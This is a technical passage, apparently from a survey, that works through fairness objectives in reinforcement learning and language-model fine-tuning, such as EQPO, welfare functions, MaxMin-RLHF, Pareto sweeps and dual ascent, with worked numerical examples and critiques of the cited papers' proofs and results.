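Under EQPO each case has a weight of 1/√N, so a group's total weight is N/√N = √N. The minority's share becomes

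√1 / (√1 + √100) = 1/11 = 9.1%

This is 9.2 times as much, although the majority still has 91%. If the model were half as accurate for the minority, the minority's weight would double and its share would be 2/12, or 17%.

Weights of 1/N would give each group half. Dai and colleagues tried this but chose the square root because the larger weights made training unstable. With 1/N weights, accuracy was slightly higher (79.4% compared with 78.7%) and true positive rates differed less between groups. With the square root, F1 scores were higher on average (0.302 compared with 0.272) and varied less between groups.

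### The KL term and the proof

EQPO's stated objective includes the usual penalty on KL divergence from the reference model, but Dai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero in all their experiments, so their results show how the weights work without it.

With the KL penalty on, the weights would also leave the model free to move further from the reference for minority patients than for majority patients. In the formula for the best policy, the reward enters through r/β, so multiplying a group's reward by ten is the same as dividing β by ten for that group. GRPO's normalised rewards make this only approximate. The extra freedom could be useful if the reference is worse for the minority, but it would also give those patients less protection from flaws in the reward.

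Dai and colleagues argue in an appendix that EQPO must end with a smaller spread in accuracy between groups than GRPO. They assume that the groups start with equal accuracy and that each group improves in proportion to its total weight in the updates. They also assume that the groups' questions are about equally hard, that learning from one group's cases doesn't systematically favour either group, and that the typical size of an advantage stays constant. As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows until it balances the reward. They call this a finite KL budget and conclude that the minority then keeps its larger share, because any later shift towards the majority would exceed the budget.

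This last step doesn't follow. The KL penalty applies to divergence on both groups, so the policy could move back towards the reference on minority cases and away from it on majority cases, with the total divergence unchanged. The assumption of constant advantages also conflicts with the paper's observation that they vanish when all the answers agree, which happens more often as the model improves. The assumption that both groups start with equal accuracy excludes the situation that motivates the method, in which the model is already worse for the minority.

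Even if the assumptions hold, the predicted effect is modest. With a ratio of 100 to 1 and the same total improvement, the gap that opens between the groups is 99/101 of that improvement under GRPO and 9/11 under EQPO, a reduction of about a sixth.

### Results on medical scans

Dai and colleagues trained three models on seven public datasets of X-rays, CT scans, skin images, mammograms and ultrasound, with about 280,000 cases in all. They compared groups by age and sex. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. The spreads in the table are standard deviations across groups.

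| Model | Method | Accuracy | F1 | F1 spread | Accuracy spread | Gap in true positive rate | Gap in false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B | GRPO | 76.6% | 0.301 | 0.0467 | 4.76 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| QoQ-Med3-8B | EQPO | 78.7% | 0.302 | 0.0262 | 4.53 | 5.5 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-4B | GRPO | 80.0% | 0.312 | 0.0418 | 4.17 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| MedGemma-4B | EQPO | 81.8% | 0.322 | 0.0383 | 4.08 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
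| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 80.5% | 0.255 | 0.0463 | 4.68 | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | EQPO | 80.8% | 0.265 | 0.0229 | 4.41 | 5.6 | 16.8 |

EQPO's headline result is a 43.9% reduction in the F1 spread relative to GRPO on QoQ-Med3-8B, from 0.0467 to 0.0262. Accuracy rose by two percentage points, so there was no visible loss of utility. The F1 spread fell by about half on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B but by only 8% on MedGemma-4B. On QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO also had the widest F1 spread of the five methods compared with EQPO. Relative to RLOO, which had the narrowest spread of the five and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the reduction was 27%.

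However, the proof is about the spread in accuracy, which fell by only 2% to 6%. Either the group sizes differed by much less than 100 to 1, or accuracy depends on more than a group's share of the updates. The proof doesn't explain the large measured improvement in F1.

The gap between groups in the false discovery rate, which is the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong, grew on two of the three models. On QoQ-Med3-8B it rose from 16.6 to 22.7 points. The reliability of a positive diagnosis therefore varied more between groups, even though the model detected true cases at more similar rates.

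Without demographic labels, the results depended on the model. On QoQ-Med3-8B, the F1 spread fell to 0.0356, about a quarter lower than with GRPO. On MedGemma-4B, it rose from 0.0418 to 0.0547, and the gap in true positive rates rose from 6.5 to 11.6 points, although the average F1 score improved by 12.5%. One would expect this from a method that concentrates on hard cases when those cases don't coincide with a demographic group.

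Dai and colleagues also report F1 scores for each group in each dataset, and 25 of the 33 scores improved. They describe the losses among younger patients as minimal, but those losses were large in one set of skin images.

| Age group | GRPO | EQPO |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| 26–50 | 0.262 | 0.186 |
| 51–75 | 0.222 | 0.309 |
| 76 and over | 0.185 | 0.196 |

The difference between the best and worst groups' scores fell from 0.198 to 0.123, mostly because the highest score fell. The lowest score barely changed. Patients aged 26 to 50 went from the second-best score to the worst, while the oldest patients, who had started with the worst score, gained only 0.011.

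## Welfare functions as the fairness term

Any gap, spread or ratio can improve because the best-served group does worse, as happened with EQPO on skin images. A welfare function W combines everyone's returns into one number. If W rises with every party's return, a loss to the best-served group can't improve it. Training can maximise W alone, since W already reflects both the size of the returns and their distribution, or add λ·W to the objective, which is the same as setting F to −W.

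### Four formulas

Suppose one policy gives two groups returns of 10 and 2, and another gives them 5 each. The first has the higher total, 12 compared with 10.

Maximin counts only the lowest return, so it scores the policies 2 and 5. The generalised Gini function counts every return but sorts them first, from lowest to highest, and multiplies them by decreasing weights:

W = w₁·(lowest return) + w₂·(next lowest) + …, with w₁ > w₂ > … > 0

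With weights of 1 and 0.5, the policies score 2 + 5 = 7 and 5 + 2.5 = 7.5.

Nash welfare is the product of the returns, here 20 and 25. Researchers usually maximise its logarithm, the sum of the returns' logarithms. α-fairness comes from network engineering, where engineers use it to share bandwidth. It is the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over all returns u, or of ln u when α = 1. As α rises from 0, the objective moves from the plain total, through Nash welfare at α = 1, towards maximin.

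| Welfare function | (10, 2) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Total return (α = 0) | 12 | 10 |
| α = 0.5 | 9.15 | 8.94 |
| Nash welfare, as logarithms (α = 1) | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| α = 2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 1 and 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Maximin | 2 | 5 |

The parameter value therefore determines which policy scores higher. The equal policy does so when α is above about 0.65, or when the second Gini weight is below 0.6.

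Logarithms need positive returns, so programs often add a constant to every return, and this can change the ranking too. If the constant is 10, Nash welfare becomes 20 × 12 = 240 for the unequal policy and 15 × 15 = 225 for the equal one. Adding a constant does not change the Gini ranking, but changing one group's units can. If the second group's returns were recorded in units five times as large, the policies would have returns of (10, 0.4) and (5, 1), and the unequal one would win by 5.4 to 3.5. Nash welfare without the added constant would still rank the equal policy first.

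### No negative weights

The gradient of W is a weighted sum of the gradients of the groups' returns. The weights are w₁, w₂ and so on for the generalised Gini function, and 1/J_i^α for α-fairness, where J_i is the return of group i. At returns of 10 and 2, the Nash weights (α = 1) are 0.1 and 0.5. Because all these weights are positive, cutting the return of 10 to 9 while leaving the other at 2 always lowers W, whereas it can raise an objective that has a strong disparity penalty.

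For two groups of equal size, the generalised Gini function is in fact a disparity penalty with a safe λ. If the weights add up to 1, then

W = average return − ½·(w₁ − w₂)·|J_A − J_B|

so λ is half the difference between the weights. Because w₂ is positive, λ stays below 0.5, the point at which the better-off group's weight would turn negative. Maximin corresponds to λ = 0.5 exactly. The better-off group's weight is then zero, so cutting its return from 10 to 5 for no reason costs nothing.

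A welfare function can still favour taking from one group to help another. For example, it can rank returns of (5, 5) above (10, 2), even though moving from the second to the first lowers one group's return by 5 and raises the other's by only 3. If U is a lender's profit, training can also lower a group's return because doing so increases profit. Adding λ·W reduces the incentive to do this but does not rule it out.

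### A coin flip

When returns depend on chance, a designer can compute welfare from each person's expected return, or compute the welfare of each possible outcome and then average. Suppose a lender flips a coin to decide which of two applicants gets a loan worth 10 to either of them. Each applicant's expected return is 5, and the Gini welfare of (5, 5) is 7.5. But the outcome is always (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with a welfare of 5, so the average welfare is 5.

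| Policy | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 7.5 | 5 |
| Always choose the first applicant | 5 | 5 |
| Give each a smaller loan worth 4 | 6 | 6 |

Expected welfare gives the same score to a coin flip that decides which of two people gets a loan and a policy that always gives it to the same person. The welfare of expected returns gives them different scores, but it ranks the coin flip above giving both people smaller loans, even though the flip leaves one of them with nothing. Expected returns are a good description of how the two people fare if they apply many times, because their luck evens out. If each applies only once, expected welfare better reflects how unequal the result will be.

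Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object to welfare functions in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (2026) for a related reason: one number can hide which agents are treated unequally. They propose instead to limit a measure that tracks each agent. It is calculated by finding how far each agent's outcome is from the mean, beyond a tolerance, and then measuring how unevenly these excess distances are spread across agents.

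This measure is seriously flawed because it can give unequal outcomes a perfect score of 0. Two agents are always equally far from their mean, so (10, 2) scores the same as (5, 5). With no tolerance, four agents at (10, 10, 2, 2) also score 0, and moving 2 units from a rich agent to a poor one worsens the score to 2. This contradicts the paper's proposition that such transfers never make the score worse. Nguyen and colleagues suggest scoring agents above and below the mean separately, which would at least show which agents are ahead.

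### Why the past matters

The welfare of a whole sequence can differ from the sum of the welfare at each step. Suppose a lender has two applicants and gives one of them a loan worth 1 in each of two rounds. Each round has a Gini welfare of 0.5 whoever gets the loan, so the sum is always 1. If the applicants take turns, their totals are (1, 1) and the welfare of the sequence is 1.5. If the same applicant gets both loans, the totals are (2, 0) and the welfare of the sequence is 1.

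The best action can therefore depend on what each party has already received. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a policy has one unit left to give. If the parties already have 10 and 2, giving the unit to the second produces (10, 3), with a welfare of 8, while giving it to the first produces (11, 2), with a welfare of 7.5. If they have 2 and 10, the first party should get the unit. A policy can't make this choice if its input is the current state without the totals.

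The remedy is to add the running totals to the state and to pay a reward equal to the change in welfare at each step. If R is the list of totals so far and r the list of new rewards, the step's reward is

W(R + r) − W(R)

When the changes in welfare at each step are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final welfare minus the welfare of the starting totals. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then maximise this difference.

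The paper sets out to maximise the welfare of expected returns and criticises earlier work for using expected welfare, but it maximises expected welfare too. Its theorem treats the two as the same, although in the coin flip example the welfare of expected returns is 7.5 and the expected welfare is 5. They are guaranteed to be equal only when the returns don't depend on chance.

Maximising the welfare of expected returns does not require a policy that remembers past rewards. Expected returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state at each step. A policy that depends only on the current state and step can match these frequencies for any policy with memory, although it may have to randomise.

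### Reshaping a frozen policy

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* uses the welfare reward to adjust a frozen policy π that somebody has already trained for total reward. A small separate network, called QFair, estimates Q, the welfare still to be gained if the agent takes a given action now and follows π afterwards. The new policy is

π′(a) = π(a)·exp( Q(a)/β ) / Z

This is the closed-form optimum from earlier, with π as the reference policy, Q in place of the reward, and β set so that the KL divergence from π meets a chosen limit. To train QFair, the researchers run the frozen policy with a few random actions mixed in and label each step with the totals so far and the change in welfare. They don't need to run a new policy in the environment.

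The program they run differs from this formula. It rescales QFair's scores at each step to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, multiplies them by a strength λ and adds them to π's own scores for the actions. With two actions, the rescaled scores are +1 and −1 whether the difference in welfare is 0.01 or 100. At λ = 1, the fairer action's odds rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, in both cases. The size of the adjustment therefore doesn't depend on the size of the welfare difference. The program also doesn't enforce the KL limit.

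The researchers adjusted policies trained with three standard algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and compared them with policies trained from the start on the generalised Gini function using the same algorithms. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations closest to equal and protected the scarcer species best. In the other two tasks, an agent moves around a grid collecting several kinds of resource, and fairness means collecting similar amounts of each. With PPO, adjusting a policy and training one from the start gave clearly different results.

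| Task | Policy | Total reward | Least-collected resource | Most-collected resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 3 resources | PPO | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| | Adjusted PPO | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| | PPO trained on Gini welfare | 280 | 57 | 146 |
| Harvest, 4 crops | PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| | Adjusted PPO | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| | PPO trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment spread the reward somewhat more evenly, but the amount of the least-collected resource was still practically zero. Retraining raised that amount substantially but reduced the total reward by 3% in one task and 31% in the other. Retraining with A2C and DQN was much less successful and left the amount below 3 in both tasks.

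One plausible reason for the adjusted policy's weakness is that reaching a neglected resource takes many steps in a row. QFair assumes that the old policy takes over after the first step, and the old policy would turn back. The KL limit also discourages large detours. The method suits the otter simulation better because a single action, such as controlling the otters, affects the balance at once.

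The adjusted PPO policy also earned 15% more than the original in the harvest task. The original was trained to maximise the total, so it can't have learned the task very well, and part of the improvement may come from correcting its mistakes.

### Agents that update in turn

*α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* trains several agents together to maximise the sum of α-fair utilities. Its central quantity is a fair advantage, which adds up the agents' ordinary advantages with different weights:

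A_fair = Σ A_j / (ν + V_j)^α

V_j is agent j's expected return from the start of the episode, and ν is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. If two agents have expected returns of 10 and 2 and ν is negligible, the poorer agent's advantage counts 2.2 times as much as the richer agent's at α = 0.5, 5 times at α = 1 and 11 times at α = 1.5. Because the formula uses expected returns, a coin flip during the episode counts as fair, and the agents don't need to remember past rewards.

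At each round of training, the agents update in a random order. Each one looks for the policy with the highest average fair advantage, given the changes that earlier agents have just made, within the trust region

KL( old policy ‖ new policy ) ≤ δ

The researchers prove that an idealised version never lowers welfare and approaches policies where no agent can raise welfare by changing its own policy alone. These policies may not be the best the agents could reach together. The idealised version replaces the limit with a KL penalty, and the proof requires a very large weight on that penalty. With two agents, a discount factor of 0.99, α = 1, ν = 1 and advantages no larger than 1, the formula gives a weight of about 159,000, which would allow only tiny updates. The practical algorithms instead use a limit δ that the designer chooses, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

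The tests used two games about shared resources. In Common Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave enough of them. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river instead of picking. Agents trained with the fair algorithms, with α at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, generally shared the apples more equally than agents trained with the same algorithms on the total. They also picked slightly more apples in Common Harvest, while the difference in CleanUp was minimal. A higher α mostly meant a more equal split, but the PPO-style version with α = 1.5 had sharp drops in CleanUp because it puts so much weight on whichever agent is learning worst, and a tighter KL limit helped only partly.

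An earlier PPO method that used the α = 1 objective without such guarantees did about as well as the TRPO-style version in Common Harvest and seemed to do better than both new algorithms in CleanUp. The improvement therefore seems to come more from the welfare function than from the trust-region theory. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, because the shaded bands on the curves show variation over time within training, not between repeated runs.

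### Logarithms in language-model training

*TriAlign* applies Nash welfare to language models that adapt their answers to a user's profile. Such models can be less accurate for some users than for others, even on questions with one right answer. *TriAlign* cites an earlier finding that one model was 62% accurate for Obama supporters and 54% accurate for Trump supporters.

The method treats each social group as an agent with return R_i and maximises the average of

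R_i + λ·ln(R_i + ε)

where ε is a small constant. Training is offline, under the KL limit described earlier. The model learns to imitate each recorded answer with a weight of

exp(A/β)·(Q + ε)^(λ/β)

where Q is the answer's estimated return and A its advantage.

Among answers to the same question for the same user, the second factor correctly follows a logarithmic scale, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 matters as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. Between groups, it wrongly favours those that are already better served. The slope of λ·ln(R) is λ/R, so a group with a return of 0.3 should count three times as much as one with a return of 0.9, but at λ = β the factor gives the first group's answers a third of the weight of the second's. The exact solution divides by a normalising constant for each situation, which would remove this effect, but the training loss omits that constant. The advantage also compares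 each answer with the average across groups, which further lowers the weight of poorly served groups.

The method may therefore work mainly by imitating the most accurate answers. This can still help every group, because the correct answer is the same for all of them.

TriAlign's reward also contains an ordinary disparity penalty, proportional to the distance between an answer's correctness and the average correctness across groups. If only one of eight groups gets a correct answer, the average is 1/8, so the correct answer is 7/8 from the average and each wrong answer is 1/8 from it. The correct answer therefore gets seven times the penalty of a wrong one. The logarithm can't penalize a correct answer more than a wrong one, because it rises with every group's return.

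To build the training data, the researchers had eight copies of a model answer each question for different simulated users, over up to four rounds. After each round, the copies received feedback on how their answers disagreed. This produced about 30,000 recorded sequences from 75 social groups, which the researchers used to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They tested the fine-tuned model on only six groups, defined by gender and social class.

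| Benchmark | Version | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | Original model | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| | Without the Nash term | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| | Without the disparity penalty | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| | Full TriAlign | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Original model | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| | Without the Nash term | 78.6% | 71.3% |
| | Without the disparity penalty | 77.8% | 74.3% |
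| | Full TriAlign | 80.5% | 80.0% |

On StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, removing the Nash term lowered the worst group's score by 16 points and the average by 8. This is good evidence that the term helps, whatever the mechanism, though the training data included StereoSet questions. The model had not trained on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but the sample was only about 70 questions per group, so the worst group's gain from the Nash term amounts to about six questions. When the prompt stated the desired style, the worst group on MMLU-Pro was still 7.4 points below the average, compared with 8.1 for the original model.

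### Adding and multiplying

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, start from the idea that a reward model distributes a resource, namely reward, among its training examples. For each pair of answers, let a be the margin by which the model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one. In their main experiments, they measure equality by

E = (Σa)² / Σa²

For margins of 10 and 2, E is 144/104 = 1.38. For 5 and 5 it is 2, the highest possible value for two examples. E is not a welfare function. Halving both margins leaves it unchanged, and cutting the 10 to 2 raises it to 2. It therefore needs a separate utility term, and Ouyang and colleagues combine the two in two ways:

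U + λ·E  or  U·E^γ

U is the average log probability that the model ranks a pair correctly, so it is never positive. In the multiplied version, a negative U means that raising E lowers the objective. With U = −0.5 and γ = 0.5, for example, raising E from 1 to 2 lowers the product from −0.5 to −0.71. Maximising the formula as printed would therefore make the margins less equal. Rewards became more even in the experiments, so the code may differ from the formula.

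Both versions also address only part of the problem they are meant to solve. Ouyang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model gave much higher scores to answers in its helpfulness data than to answers in its harmlessness data, which could lead a policy to favour helpfulness over safety. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers score −1 and −2 in one kind of data and −4 and −5 in the other. Both margins are 1, so E is already at its maximum, even though scores in the two kinds of data differ by 3. E can affect that difference only indirectly.

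The equality term barely changed the reward models' accuracy. The ordinary model ranked 73.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 73.6% when the term was added and 74.0% when it was multiplied in. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the same terms to DPO, using the policy's implicit rewards, and measured how often the resulting answers beat a baseline's after correcting for length.

| Training method | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
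|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| DPO with added equality term | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| DPO with multiplied equality term | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| DPO with a length correction | 20.9% | 20.0% |

The equality terms improved quality about as much as an existing correction for length. As the researchers raised λ, quality first improved and then declined, and they settled on 0.1. These results are about the quality of answers, not the treatment of people. The only evidence on social groups comes from one test with pairs of sentences, one more stereotypical than the other. The ordinary reward model tended to score the more stereotypical sentence higher, and the fairer models scored the two more alike.

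### Averaged preferences

A reward model can also be unfair because it averages people who disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on everybody's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of the data come from a majority that prefers answer A to answer B 90% of the time, and 20% from a minority that prefers A 10% of the time. The average preference for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so the model scores A higher than B by ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. A model trained only on the minority's data would score A lower than B by ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Fine-tuning with a small β then amplifies the majority's preference, as in preference collapse.

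In one demonstration, most of the simulated raters liked positive film reviews and a minority liked concise ones. A model fine-tuned on the single reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse off a group is than it would be under a policy trained for that group alone. The bound is larger for groups that are smaller or more distinctive, and it falls as β rises, since a strong KL penalty keeps all the policies close to the reference. They call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But if two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both, no matter how many reward models are used in training, so the choice of objective only determines how the loss is divided between them.

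Learning the preferences separately makes that choice possible. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* separates the preference groups when it trains the reward. In a controlled test without noise, overall accuracy rose from 46.9% to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

Chakraborty and colleagues sort people into clusters with similar preferences and fit one reward model to each, using an algorithm that alternates between the two steps. The policy then maximises the average reward of whichever cluster has the lowest:

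max over π of [ min over clusters u of U_u(π) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

*MPO* (2025) relates maximin to the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of rewards. Maximin maximises the same sum, but with the weights chosen to make it as low as possible, so the weight goes to the cluster that is currently doing worst.

Under maximin, the size of a cluster no longer matters. If two clusters prefer different answers, each giving its favourite a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, then the maximin policy gives each answer half the time, whether the minority is 20% of the population or 1%. This protects small groups, but it would also give a small cluster of careless raters the same influence.

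Maximin also has to compare rewards between groups, but preference data don't provide a common scale. They determine only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all the minority's scores fits the data equally well. The majority would then always appear worse off, and training would ignore the minority. One solution is to measure each group's reward relative to its reward under π_ref, which cancels the added constant.

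Group-robust preference optimisation avoids the constant by applying maximin to each group's training loss in methods such as DPO, where only differences between answers count. But a high loss doesn't always mean the model serves a group badly. If a group's members disagree half the time, no model can predict their choices, and the group's loss stays high however much weight the group gets.

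## Choosing the weights, or replacing them with limits

The lender has to choose λ before training, but it can't predict how large a gap a given λ will leave, because the effect depends on β and on the units of profit and unfairness. In the earlier lending example with a penalty on the squared gap, reducing the gap in approval rates to 0.20 requires λ = 0.98 at β = 1 and λ = 3.4 at β = 10.

The scale of each objective still matters even when the weights add up to one, as they do in the KL-regularised update in *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). With weights of 0.5 each, an objective whose returns differ by 100 between actions will dominate one whose returns differ by 0.1.

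Cimpean and colleagues argue that the people responsible for a real system can't describe the trade-off they want in advance. A designer can instead let them choose from a range of trained policies, or ask them for a limit in units they understand, such as a gap of at most five percentage points.

### Sweeping the fairness weight

A sweep trains one policy for each of several values of λ. The policies that no other policy beats on both utility and fairness approximate the Pareto frontier. In the lending example at β = 1, a sweep gives these results.

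| λ | Gap in approval rates | Utility | KL from the old scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.024 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.048 |

Raising λ changes the gap a lot when λ is small and only a little when λ is large, so it makes sense to multiply λ by a constant factor at each step instead of adding a constant amount. As λ increases, the KL divergence falls and then rises. It falls at first because maximizing profit alone raises men's approval rate well above the scorecard's, and a moderate penalty undoes part of that change. It rises again because a stronger penalty raises women's approval rate far above the scorecard's.

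The main drawback of a sweep is computing time, because every value needs a full training run. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), half of a neural network's parameters had to be set to zero. Finding a penalty weight that came within one percentage point of this target took seven runs, two to bracket the weight and five to narrow the range. A sweep over five values each of λ and β takes 25 runs, and adding a second fairness measure with five weights raises that to 125.

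Cimpean and colleagues avoid separate runs by training a single network to approximate all the non-dominated policies. They tested it on simulated hiring and fraud detection. For teams of 20 employees, the best policies nearly eliminated the differences between men and women but were less successful at treating similar applicants alike.

### Policies that a weighted sum never selects

A sweep over λ can miss good policies, however small its steps. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, illustrate this with three policies and two kinds of unfairness, one in the decisions and one in their outcomes. The last two columns below are not in the paper. They combine the two scores using a weight α of 0.6 on decisions and 0.4 on outcomes. Lower values are better throughout.

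| Policy | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Neither A nor C beats B on both measures, yet B never has the lowest weighted sum. A has the lowest when α is above 1/6, C has the lowest when it is below, and at exactly 1/6 they tie while B is worse than both. On a graph of the two measures, B lies on the wrong side of the straight line between A and C. (By the paper's own formulas, C's unfairness in outcomes should be 0.90, which would take it off the frontier. The printed numbers still illustrate the geometry.)

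Mixing policies removes the problem. If the decision-maker follows A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, the average scores are 0.4 and 0.62, which is better than B. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that a mixture's value is the average of its policies' values, so once mixing is allowed, only the convex part of the frontier matters. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the frontier then lies on the surface of a convex polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. For K objectives, a mixture of at most K of these policies is enough to reach the best point, so utility and one fairness cost require at most two.

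Mixing policies helps even more when the penalty is on an absolute gap. Suppose one policy gives men a return of 10 and women 6, and another gives men 5 and women 7. The gaps are 4 and 2, but an even mixture of the two policies gives men 7.5 and women 6.5, a gap of 1.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirm in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but not if they must be deterministic. Even with randomisation, adjusting the weight λ can be a poor way to choose among these policies. Along a straight edge of the frontier, all the points tie at one value of λ, and any other value moves the policy to one end. For a single decision, the KL term helps by making the objective strictly concave, so the best policy changes gradually with λ, as in the lending table.

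Averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, so to mix them exactly, a system has to keep both and pick one at random at the start of each episode. The people it affects may reasonably object that their treatment depends on a random choice.

### The weighted maximum

Bian and colleagues use a different way of combining the two measures, which doesn't need mixing. Let Δ₁ be the unfairness in decisions and Δ₂ the unfairness in outcomes. Instead of adding them, the method looks for the policy with the lowest value of

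max{ α·Δ₁, (1−α)·Δ₂ }

In the three-policy example, this selects B for any α between about 0.40 and 0.64. When there are many policies, the best one usually makes the two terms equal, so α fixes the ratio between the two kinds of unfairness. That is why Qiu and colleagues find the weighted maximum easier to steer than a weighted sum. A designer can apply it to utility and fairness by replacing Δ₁ with the shortfall from the highest achievable utility and Δ₂ with F.

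The maximum depends only on the larger term, so two policies can tie even when one is better on the smaller term. Bian and colleagues break ties by choosing the policy with the lowest sum of the terms. They repeat the search for each α in a grid and pick the resulting policy with the highest expected reward. Utility therefore affects only the choice among policies already on the fairness frontier.

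The researchers compared this method with a weighted-sum version on data from 18,276 Belgian motor insurance customers and 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme. They generated the insurance premiums because the data contained none.

| Data | Method | Reward | Unfairness in decisions | Unfairness in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Reward only | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| | Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
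| | Weighted maximum | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Programme | Reward only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| | Weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| | Weighted maximum | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the insurance data, each method is better on one measure, so they have found different trade-offs. On the programme data, the weighted maximum is better on both. That difference must come from estimation error or from the slack that the method allows in its search. The shape of the frontier can't explain it, because no policy can beat the exact optimum of a weighted sum on both measures. With a counterfactual measure of fairness, the two methods' results on the programme data were nearly identical. The geometric argument for the weighted maximum is sound, but these experiments on one-off decisions add little support to it.

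### A limit with a learned weight

A designer can also state the largest acceptable unfairness, ε, and let training find λ. The problem is then to maximise U(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) subject to F(π) ≤ ε. Dual ascent alternates between improving the policy with the current λ and updating λ:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η·(F(π) − ε) )

Here η is a step size. λ rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it. FARO, the method for fair reward models, learns its weights in a similar way.

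Suppose the lender limits its squared gap to 0.04, which means a gap of at most 0.20. It starts from λ = 0 with a step size of 5 and β = 1, and finds the best policy for each λ before updating λ.

| Update | λ | Gap | F | F − ε | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.261 | +0.221 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.185 | 0.034 | −0.006 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.188 | 0.035 | −0.005 | 1.05 |

The first update overshoots, and later ones lower λ towards 0.98, where the gap is exactly 0.20. In practice, training takes only one or a few gradient steps between updates to λ, so the policy is still changing when λ is adjusted, and λ can oscillate.

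The final λ is also what economists call the shadow price of the limit, the amount the objective would gain per unit of loosening. If the lender raises ε from 0.04 to 0.05, the predicted gain is about 0.98 × 0.01, or 0.0098. The actual gain is 0.0089, because λ falls as the limit loosens. Only 0.0064 of this is extra utility. The rest comes from a smaller KL penalty, since the policy no longer has to move as far from the scorecard. So λ measures the gain in utility alone only when there is no KL term. If the policy would satisfy the limit anyway, λ is zero.

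The limit means the same thing when other settings change. At β = 10, the lender can use the same ε, and dual ascent will find the λ needed to meet the limit, which is 3.4.

Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed and learned weights on a classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for dual ascent, which learns the weight, 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy with dual ascent was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable penalty weight, so the experiment shows only that a learned weight needs less tuning. Learning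 the weight added about 5% to the running time in this task and less than 2% in the sparsity task.

### Constrained policy optimisation

With dual ascent, the policy may break the limit for much of training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) tries to keep within it at every update. CPO treats unfairness as a cost that accumulates over time, like a reward with the opposite purpose, and sets a limit d on the expected total. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, give the update. From the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy with the highest average advantage, subject to two conditions:

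J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C)/(1−γ) ≤ d

KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ

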